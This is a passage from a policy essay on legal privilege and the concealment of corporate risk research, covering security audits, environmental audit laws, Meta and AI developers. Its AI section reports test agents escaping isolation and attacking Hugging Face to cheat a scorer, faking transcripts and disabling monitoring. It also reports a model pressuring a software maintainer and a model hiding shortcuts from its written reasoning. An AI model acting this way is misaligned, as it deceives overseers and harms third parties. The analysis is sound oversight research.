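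The ruling may not be the only cause. Insurers send many cases to law firms that charge low rates and can handle thousands of incidents a year, and those firms tend to keep documentation to a minimum anyway. Schwarcz and colleagues would keep legal protection but attach it to the investigation itself, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and require companies to disclose specific technical evidence separately.

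### Security tests before a break-in

Companies also test their security before anything has gone wrong, when they have little hope of keeping the results privileged. Premera Blue Cross, an American health insurer, had a data breach in 2015 and tried to withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court did not allow this because the audits were a normal part of running the business, even though lawyers had supervised them.

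If fear of discovery strongly discouraged companies from studying risks, it should discourage these tests. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the danger of this was more theoretical than real, because companies care more about preventing a break-in than about avoiding an awkward document. Some lawyers worried that it deterred a few clients.

The lack of protection had a clearer effect on how assessments were worded. Several lawyers said they tried to prevent written assessments that showed glaring weaknesses. One described a report covered in red warnings as "a plaintiff's dream" and told the security team to leave it as a draft.

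This is good evidence against the idea that companies will study risks only if the law keeps the results secret, but it may not apply equally to research on harm to customers. A company has a strong reason to look for security weaknesses because a break-in hurts the company itself, whereas much of the harm from a cigarette or an addictive app falls on the user. The evidence is also limited because security specialists rarely meet the companies that never order a test.

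### State laws on environmental audits

Environmental audits are a useful comparison because some American states protect the audit itself, whether or not a lawyer directed it. In the 1980s companies complained that checking their own compliance with pollution rules created written proof that they knew of violations. Hester (2022), in *Privilege by Design*, counts 27 states that have passed audit privilege or immunity laws since 1993. Several states later repealed theirs or let them expire. A privilege law keeps audit findings from regulators and courts, except for information the company must report anyway. An immunity law reduces or removes penalties for violations that a company finds and reports.

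The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 factories to see whether state environmental audit laws had worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), two officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), report that the survey found the laws had no effect on auditing or disclosure. The table gives the main figures.

| Share of factories | States with an audit law | States with only an audit policy | States with neither |
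|---|---|---|---|
| Running audits | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Running audits four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Had reported a violation found in an audit (auditing factories only) | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Called fear of regulators using the report a very important reason not to audit (non-auditing factories only) | 47% | 36% | 57% |

The auditing rate grew by four percentage points in states with a law and by seven in states with neither a law nor a policy, and the differences were not statistically significant. The survey could still have missed a small benefit, such as a law persuading one factory in 50 to start auditing. If the three groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation puts the effect of a law on the auditing rate between minus eight and plus four percentage points.

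The last row shows that the fear is real. About half of the factories that did not audit called it very important, but only about a fifth of all the factories did not audit. In states with a law, 62 per cent of factories said it had not affected their audit programme.

The EPA had opposed privilege and immunity laws for ten years, so Stoner and Miller had a reason to welcome these results. The agency also paid for the survey, but did not design it or write the report. The response rate is a more serious problem, because only 41 per cent of the factories replied, and those with no audit programme may have been less willing to answer. All the factories had major pollution permits, so the results may not apply to small businesses.

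Inspections seem to have mattered more than secrecy. Ninety per cent of the auditing factories said that measuring compliance and finding violations before an inspector did were very important reasons to audit. In 1996 the EPA told 22 small steel mills in the Midwest that it would inspect such mills the following year, and offered reduced penalties for violations they reported. It offered no audit privilege, and 12 of the 22 reported violations. Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the effect of the reduced penalties from that of the planned inspections.

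### Did the laws reduce pollution?

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, reached a more favourable conclusion about privilege. They compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, allowing for lasting differences between industries in each state and for nationwide trends. In their two main models, privilege laws lowered emissions by about 16 and 8 per cent, while complete immunity from penalties raised them by about 12 and 4.5 per cent. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

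A model in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) helps explain how a generous reward for confessing can backfire. Suppose a hypothetical factory has a 50 per cent chance of breaking a pollution rule if it cuts corners. Inspectors catch 20 per cent of violations, and being caught costs the factory $1 million in fines and repairs. Cutting corners therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $100,000, and the factory will obey the rule if doing so costs less than that.

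The state now cuts the total cost of a self-reported violation to $100,000, and an audit costs $20,000. If a factory cuts corners, audits itself and reports any violation, its expected cost is $20,000 + 0.5 × $100,000, or $70,000. A factory that could comply for $85,000 used to do so, but now it saves money by cutting corners and reporting its violations. A factory that would have to pay $150,000 to comply never did, but it will now find and repair its violations. Both factories audit more, but pollution may rise at the first and fall at the second.

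Guerrero and Innes attribute the benefit of privilege to more auditing, but they measured emissions rather than audits. The legislatures' survey found no increase in auditing. Both results could be right if privilege made audits franker but not more common, which would support the candour argument. But something else may have changed in the same states when they passed the laws, and the factories reported their own emissions.

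The evidence on disclosure is also mixed. A later study by Stafford, cited by Guerrero and Innes, found that these policies generally made companies more likely to report violations. But according to Stafford's 2005 review, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the typical violation reported under the EPA's own policy was minor, such as a missing form. A company can therefore report many violations without revealing much about its most serious risks.

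Companies still use the state laws. Texas received 2,421 notices of planned audits and 839 reports of violations in 2019, according to Hester. In September 2025, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond advised companies on how to use the Texas law against an expected wave of lawsuits by private citizens, in *Preparing For A Wave Of Citizen Suits In Texas*. The 2019 figures show that the law is popular with companies, but not how many of the audits they would have run without it.

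### Newer studies of openness

Two recent working papers examine the effects of giving outsiders more information. Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that factories' toxic emissions fell after states passed or strengthened freedom-of-information laws. They compared pairs of factories on either side of state borders, so regional economic changes are less likely to explain the result. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied a programme that moved pollution reporting online. Reports became more complete and discharges fell, but the number of reported violations rose.

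Both papers suggest that openness can reduce harm, but they deal with information that governments hold or require. They therefore cannot show whether a company would keep running voluntary studies if outsiders could read them. Under the online reporting programme, the number of recorded problems rose while pollution fell, so counting recorded problems can mislead.

### Counting reports that nobody wrote

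Reports that lawyers prevented from being written leave an even larger gap in the evidence, because nobody can count them directly or compare their contents with the reports that exist. Researchers can learn from interviews that some lawyers stop reports, and why, but not how many weaknesses went unrepaired as a result. Surveys of auditing have a similar limit, because they count a factory that runs a frank audit the same way as one that tells its auditors to avoid the worst problem.

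Insurers could supply part of the missing number. They often pay for break-in investigations, so a researcher could use their payment records to count the investigations, then ask what share ended in a written report before and after June 2020. This comparison would be much better evidence of the Capital One ruling's effect than one lawyer's estimate.

Hester, who has worked on many environmental audits and privilege disputes, writes that nobody knows with certainty how far promises of secrecy change companies' behaviour. He proposes a field experiment to find out. To test how candid audits are, as well as how many are done, inspectors would have to check the same factories independently and compare what the protected and unprotected audits missed.

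## Have AI developers shielded risk research, and could they?

No court appears to have found that an AI developer used its lawyers to hide research on the dangers of its models. Judges have criticised or examined how OpenAI, Google and Meta handled privilege and internal records, but those cases concerned copyright and competition. Researchers at some AI companies have complained that their employers held back unwelcome findings, though mostly through publication decisions and employment contracts. In 2026 the same companies published, or let outsiders publish, some very damaging findings about their models.

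### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. Copyright owners who later sued OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets.

According to the ruling by Stein (2026) in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, OpenAI changed its explanation for deleting the datasets. In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that the company had deleted them "due to their non-use", and they repeated this in court a month later. In January 2025 Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer testifying for the company, said that its lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then told him not to answer any more questions about it. That spring OpenAI argued that the reasons were privileged,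 but said it would not stop the plaintiffs from asking about non-use. In June it withdrew two of its 2024 letters and filed versions that left out non-use. By the end of July its lawyers had written that they did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled on 24 November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion and about Library Genesis. Her grounds were that OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons it now called privileged, made a "moving target" of its claims, and put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed copyright willfully.

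District Judge Sidney Stein set her order aside on 6 February 2026. He held that OpenAI could not waive privilege by saying that nobody used a dataset, because that statement reveals no legal advice. He also found that OpenAI had always claimed privilege over its exchanges with lawyers, even if some of its later wording was "inartful" and its counsel had improperly stopped Trinh from answering a question about unprivileged facts. On the third ground, he distinguished denying willful infringement, which the plaintiffs must prove, from claiming a good-faith belief that the conduct was legal.

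To get this result, OpenAI promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was lawful, and it would risk losing the privilege if its employees testified to that belief. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, but can limit damages to $200 per work if a defendant proves good faith.

Wang had privately read a sample of the documents and rejected the crime-fraud argument, and Stein agreed. The exchanges about deletion came after the alleged piracy, and the plaintiffs had not shown enough to support a spoliation claim. Stein found her conclusion especially well founded because OpenAI had recovered and handed over versions of both datasets, although the plaintiffs say these are incomplete.

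The dispute is about copyright, and nobody in it accused OpenAI of hiding safety research. The same reasoning would apply if a developer deleted the results of a safety test. The developer could keep its lawyers' advice about the deletion secret, but an opponent could ask who had used the results, when the company deleted them and whether any copies remained.

*Kadrey v. Meta* also concerns pirated books. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material in 2024 while downloading from another shadow library, Anna's Archive. In the September 2025 order discussed earlier, the magistrate judge in the Northern District of California rejected the plaintiffs' premise that the disputed Meta document had a single primary purpose. He treated it as a collection of different things, which let him rule separately on the entries by lawyers and those by a non-lawyer.

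That approach would suit an AI developer's pre-release records for a model, where engineers, safety researchers and lawyers may all add entries to one file. Under *Kadrey*, the lawyers' entries could stay secret, but they would not protect a researcher's test scores in the same file.

### Google's chats and copied lawyers

Google has the worst court record of any major AI developer for handling internal communications. For years it automatically deleted many internal chats after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, even while facing major lawsuits. In a case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that the company had intended to keep chat evidence out of litigation. He let the jury infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

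In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the US government's case over Google's search engine, found that Google had trained employees to add lawyers to business messages whether or not they needed legal advice. He was taken aback by the "lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's case over online advertising, wrote that Google's "misuse of the attorney-client privilege" might well deserve sanctions. Neither judge imposed any, because both had already found that Google broke competition law. Google has said that it takes its duty to preserve evidence seriously and that it produced millions of documents in the government's cases.

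These findings are firmer than Judge Williams's finding of probable cause in Washington, but the judges did not examine Google's AI safety research. Google also lost all three cases. A plaintiff can prove much of a competition case from contracts and market data, whereas a claim that a developer knew its model was dangerous depends far more on what its researchers wrote to each other.

### Complaints from researchers

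The best-known complaint about AI research concerns work on AI's economic effects. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish findings on the harm AI could do to the economy. The story's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, says the change contributed to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, resigned in September after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and serving the company's interests.

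OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. It also runs an Economic Research Exchange, which supports outside researchers selected by OpenAI to do "bold, independent inquiry" into AI's effects on work and the economy. The programme would answer the complaint well if those researchers published findings that embarrassed the company. Cunningham's message is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because he put his name to it, but it gives his view of the team's position. The reports contain no claim that lawyers edited or blocked any study.

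Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that the attention on OpenAI made it hard to publish on every topic he thought important, though he considered some limits on publishing reasonable in industry. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its members to other teams. Google similarly decided to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access to the models and some of its independence. Moving a team can make new problems harder to find, even though it doesn't hide the team's existing findings.

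Some companies have used contracts to discourage criticism. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind employees in Britain had signed lifelong agreements not to criticise the company publicly. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the agreements, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google said it does not apply the restriction to former employees, has removed the lifelong term from new contracts, and gives staff internal channels for safety concerns. Employees want the term removed from old contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who told the Post that even an unenforceable clause exists "to basically intimidate people".

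Like restricted access, a ban on criticism may prevent the leaks and public warnings that lead to lawsuits, but it does not stop legal discovery. OpenAI released most former employees from similar terms in 2024, after a public outcry.

Only the State of Florida has made an accusation close to the ones against the tobacco companies. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. But in its complaint, the office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them first-hand. The six Meta researchers, by contrast, gave Congress internal documents and sworn declarations.

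### Damaging findings that came out in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and then let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

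METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was embarrassing for OpenAI. The company had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and cheat it. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and invited them back twice, in part to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out.

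OpenAI still controlled a good deal of the investigation. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The company could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and METR paraphrased others. As a safeguard, METR stated at the start of the public report that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so.

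METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Anthropic has also given METR material that the public could not see. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model was too small and its questions too coarse. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR could read, including Anthropic's internal review of the report, some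 results of internal monitoring, and five passages missing from the public version. Readers with only the public version could not have checked Anthropic's case as thoroughly.

In October, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each published an account of a test the institute ran in July, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The same month, Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

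Google's disclosure is the best evidence of voluntary openness among these cases, because outsiders would probably never have noticed the error. By contrast, Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself, and a government body ran the Mythos 5 test. None of the four cases shows how many other findings the companies did not disclose.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take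 trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts only confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

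The fear of leaks to rivals is reasonable, but trade secrets and evidence of danger often overlap. A description of how a developer trained a model to work on its own for days would interest a competitor and help an outsider judge how hard the model is to control. An evaluator may therefore have to cut details that support its conclusion. Unlike attorney privilege, trade secrecy can protect the facts themselves. In December 2025, the AI company xAI relied on trade secrecy to challenge a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

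In a lawsuit, trade secrecy gives much weaker protection than attorney privilege, because a judge will usually make the company show the material to the other side under a confidentiality order.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

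If the figures are right, about two-thirds of the known incidents were missing from OpenAI's public statements. That would not by itself prove deception, because OpenAI may have counted incidents differently for the investigators or published only those it thought serious. No court has tested the claim. Bonta announced the investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and included the figure in a complaint less than seven weeks later. Unlike most private plaintiffs, an attorney general can demand information before filing a lawsuit.

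Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the suit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report published a month later, according to which more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

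Other developers may conclude they should publish less. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety, and it is harder to accuse a company of such deception if it discloses a problem promptly than if the problem comes out later. OpenAI could not have kept this incident secret anyway, because Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in.

### What developers must disclose

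In California and the European Union, AI developers now have disclosure duties that tobacco companies and Meta did not have for their research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use only internally.

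These duties apply no matter who carries out the assessment. A developer could have its lawyers run the whole process and keep their advice secret, but it would still have to publish the summary. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lawyer who softened the summary too much could create a new violation.

SB 53 leaves developers room to disclose little. It doesn't prescribe which tests to run, and developers can leave awkward details out of their summaries. They may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which helps future plaintiffs by preserving the text withheld from the public.

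Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' research into faking their own transcripts might qualify, but a company lawyer could argue that it doesn't. The public has no right to see the individual reports.

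The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a detailed risk report on each model. The Commission can demand documents and, from August 2026, fine these developers. If the EU's courts extended *Akzo Nobel* from competition investigations to these demands, a developer could not withhold its in-house lawyers' comments on a risk report. Most of the information the EU collects goes to officials, so the public learns less from it than the regulator does.

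### Which practices would work for an AI developer?

An AI developer could copy most of what the tobacco companies and Meta are said to have done, but with different results:

| Practice | How well it would work |
|---|---|
| Marking routine test results as privileged | Pointless against a determined opponent |
| Softening a report's wording | Easy, but the test records would contradict it |
| Having lawyers run the investigation of an incident | Easy |
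| Restricting access for security reasons | Easy to justify; a weak barrier to leaks and none to discovery |
| Sharing results with evaluators while claiming privilege | Hard |
| Deleting logs and old models | Easy as routine housekeeping; risky once a lawsuit is likely |
| Not running a test | Easy unless a law or public promise requires it; outsiders can sometimes run it later |
| Hiding an incident that harms another company | Pointless |

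AI tests produce far more records than the final report. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 programming tasks and the model sabotages 30 of them. If a lawyer has the summary changed from "sabotage" to "anomalies", the transcripts of all 1,000 tasks and the code that scored them still exist, and a plaintiff can request both. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

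The plaintiff can also ask to test the model itself, since the federal rules allow a party to test relevant items. If the true rate of sabotage is 3 per cent, an expert who repeats the test on the saved model will find between 19 and 41 cases about 95 per cent of the time. A count in that range is close enough to the original 30 to expose a misleading summary.

An AI developer that avoids a test hides less than Meta could by avoiding a survey, because a saved model can be tested later. An expert in 2030 could test a model saved in 2026 for a danger that its developer never looked for, while nobody can go back and survey the teenagers of 2022. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers it learned in training, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

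This only works if the developer kept the model and the software around it. Some dangers also appear only at a scale that outsiders could hardly afford to reproduce. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. Research on how chatbots affect users' mental health or jobs has the same weakness as Meta's surveys, because the users will have changed.

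A plaintiff's ability to repeat a test can also count against her. If a developer's lawyers order a test for a pending lawsuit, the results are probably work product, and the plaintiff can get them only by showing that she has no substantial equivalent. The developer can respond that she can run the test herself. She might win by showing that the computing would cost her millions of dollars, but that argument is harder to make than it would be if she were seeking the results of a survey of teenagers.

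The records may be misleading. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Google's training error illustrates a more serious problem. A developer that penalised a model for writing about its misbehaviour would get cleaner transcripts from a model that still misbehaved. The effect would be much like telling researchers to avoid the word "illegal", except that there would be no earlier draft for comparison. Google cites the error as an example of why it avoids such penalties, and there is no public evidence that any developer has used them to keep evidence from a court.

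Deleting records is now risky for the largest developers. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to keep everything relating "in any way" to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. A developer that claimed work product for nearly all its safety research, as the tobacco companies did, would also struggle to explain deleting any of it. But records of the tests that developers ran before anyone threatened to sue may already be gone.

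Sharing research with outside evaluators makes privilege harder to claim. A company that voluntarily shows a document to an evaluator such as METR usually gives up attorney-client privilege over it, unless the evaluator is helping the company's lawyers give legal advice. Work-product protection can remain, since the evaluator is not an opponent in the lawsuit. A plaintiff can subpoena the evaluator for its copies. Evaluators who work inside a company's offices may see more than those who work remotely but leave with fewer files.

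Staff are hard to silence because so many of them leave. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune. Cunningham has also left and now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Confidentiality agreements stop former employees from taking files, but those employees still remember which tests went badly. Current employees talk too. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, although fears expressed to a reporter are much weaker evidence than the studies Haugen copied.

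AI developers also have better reasons than Meta to restrict access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could serve as instructions. Ordinary employees don't need to read that report. But these reasons don't justify hiding the overall result from the company's other safety teams, or from evaluators who have agreed to protect the details. OpenAI withheld most of its agents' raw reasoning from the public, but it gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

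The form of shielding that AI developers could most easily copy is an investigation run by lawyers after something goes wrong. A developer would have a sound claim that it expected a lawsuit, and lawyers who handle data breaches already know how to run such investigations without anyone writing a final report. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its own report and let METR publish another, and California sued OpenAI within three months. Lawyers for the next developer whose agents escape will know this, and no general rule in California or the EU requires that developer to let METR investigate.

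## What would keep risk findings within reach of outsiders?

On August 26, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment (a settlement that a court can enforce like any other judgment) that requires Meta to accept an independent auditor. The deal also provides for a research foundation. News reports such as PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) concentrated on the payments and on limits to teenagers' use, but the auditor and the foundation show how much access dozens of states could win from a company in the middle of a trial.

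### What Meta's auditor may see

Under Meta's teen social media settlement, the company and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose an auditor together. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor can question Meta's staff, inspect its systems and read raw data and "internal documents and communications". The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

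The California Attorney General calls this "expansive access", but according to JURIST it covers only nonprivileged material. A study that Meta's lawyers mark as privileged therefore stays out of the audit unless somebody successfully challenges the label, which the states would presumably have to do in court. In Oakland they would have a good chance with some of the material, because Gonzalez Rogers has already said that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice.

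The auditor's access is also limited to what is necessary to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms of the deal. That would clearly include an internal study of whether the two-hour limit works, but it might not include a study of whether Instagram's recommendations make teenagers anxious, if no term covers that harm. The Illinois Attorney General describes the job more broadly, as evaluating the "implementation and efficacy" of the terms, which would give the auditor more reason to ask for research on harm.

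The public will see only summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Parents could not then judge for themselves how often Instagram puts children in contact with dangerous adults. The audit also lasts five years, while most of Meta's obligations last ten, so nobody outside Meta will routinely check whether it meets them in the last five years.

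Critics wanted more from the settlement. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, who called the deal a "Trojan horse" for self-regulation with "no real disclosure of harm". Lawrence, who had spent only an hour on the document, also said he could see no monitoring of internal data. That goes too far, since the auditor can read raw data, but his criticism about disclosure is much stronger. Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, wants somebody independent to measure the harm young people experience, which checking compliance with a time limit does not do.

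Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others viewed the auditor as a key element of the deal, though nobody thought it perfect. The states had won a form of enforcement that New Mexico could not get in its own court order against Meta earlier that month. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, writes that neither side gets everything in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. That explains why the audit has gaps, but if a lawyer has marked a researcher's report as privileged, the researcher still can't rely on the auditor to find it.

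### The research foundation and the age checks

Meta also says it will share "consented user data" with a new independent foundation that will study teenagers' well-being, according to Bracy in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. The foundation's research could partly make up for studies Meta chooses not to run. But users who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers have had a seriously bad experience, and a fifth of them agree to take part, compared with half of the other 800. The foundation would study 440 teenagers, 40 of whom had the bad experience, and would estimate the rate at about 9 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

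Researchers can correct for some of this if they know enough about the people who refused. They would still need Meta's cooperation to run experiments on the app itself. The foundation's independence will also depend on who appoints its directors and whether Meta can withdraw the data after an unwelcome result.

The settlement addresses one form of deliberate ignorance more directly by requiring Meta, within a year, to be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. The whistleblowers said Meta's lawyers had steered researchers away from learning about users under 13. Meta will find it much harder to say it did not know about those users once it has a duty to identify them.

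A rule that requires a company to learn more about risk may also lead it to collect more data about its users. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Greene (2026) objects that adults as well as minors must undergo a "rights-threatening age estimation process".

### Keeping every version of a study

Judge Kang could order Meta to hand over earlier drafts of its research because an archive had kept them. A law could make such record-keeping routine by requiring companies to keep every version of a safety study, from the first proposal onwards, along with the data and code. This would counter deletion and most softening of language. The current duty to preserve evidence may not begin until years after a researcher has finished the work.

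A company could also prove that it had not rewritten its archive. Whenever a researcher saved a version of a study, software would compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file changes. The company would send the hash, which does not reveal the text, to an outside body that would record the date. If a court later ordered the company to produce the March draft, the file would have to match the hash from March. If no file matched, the court would know that a draft was missing, though it could not recover the text.

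The main weakness of keeping every draft is that people may write less in the first one if they know it is permanent. They may also move the discussion to the telephone, as tobacco lawyers did with Special Account No. 4. Storage is cheap, but keeping everything can harm privacy. A recording of an interview with a child, for example, should not sit in an archive for decades. A company can usually delete the recording and keep an anonymous transcript.

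The law would also have to set a long enough retention period. Under a five-year rule like the one in California's SB 53, companies could have discarded all five tobacco documents in the earlier table before any of them became public.

### A dated register of studies

Saving drafts does nothing for a study that managers turned down at the start. A register would record each study when someone proposes it, and again when managers approve, change or stop it. For the invented messaging company whose researcher studied teenagers' sleep, the entries might look like this:

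| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Researcher proposes to test whether late-night notifications affect teenagers' sleep and mood |
| 24 March | Head of research approves the study with 2,000 volunteers |
| 2 April | After legal review, researcher removes the questions about mood |
| 30 June | Researcher files the results memo |
| 14 July | Researcher proposes a follow-up on mood; head of product refuses and gives no reason |

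An outsider reading the register would learn when the questions disappeared and whom to ask about it. The entry for 2 April shows that a legal review took place but not what the lawyers advised, much as an entry in a privilege log would. The register would also help settle disputes such as the one over when Meta approved Project Horton.

Drug companies already work under a similar system. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors to register most drug trials after the earliest phase and to post the results of many. Sponsors have often posted results late, so a register of product research would need a regulator willing to impose fines.

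A regulator could check the register against other records, such as payments to survey firms or use of computing power. Random checks would detect frequent omissions far more reliably than a single one. If a company left out a tenth of its studies and an inspector picked 30 studies at random from those other records, the chance of finding at least one omission would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the company ran 200 studies and hid only the most embarrassing one, the chance of finding it would be 15 per cent.

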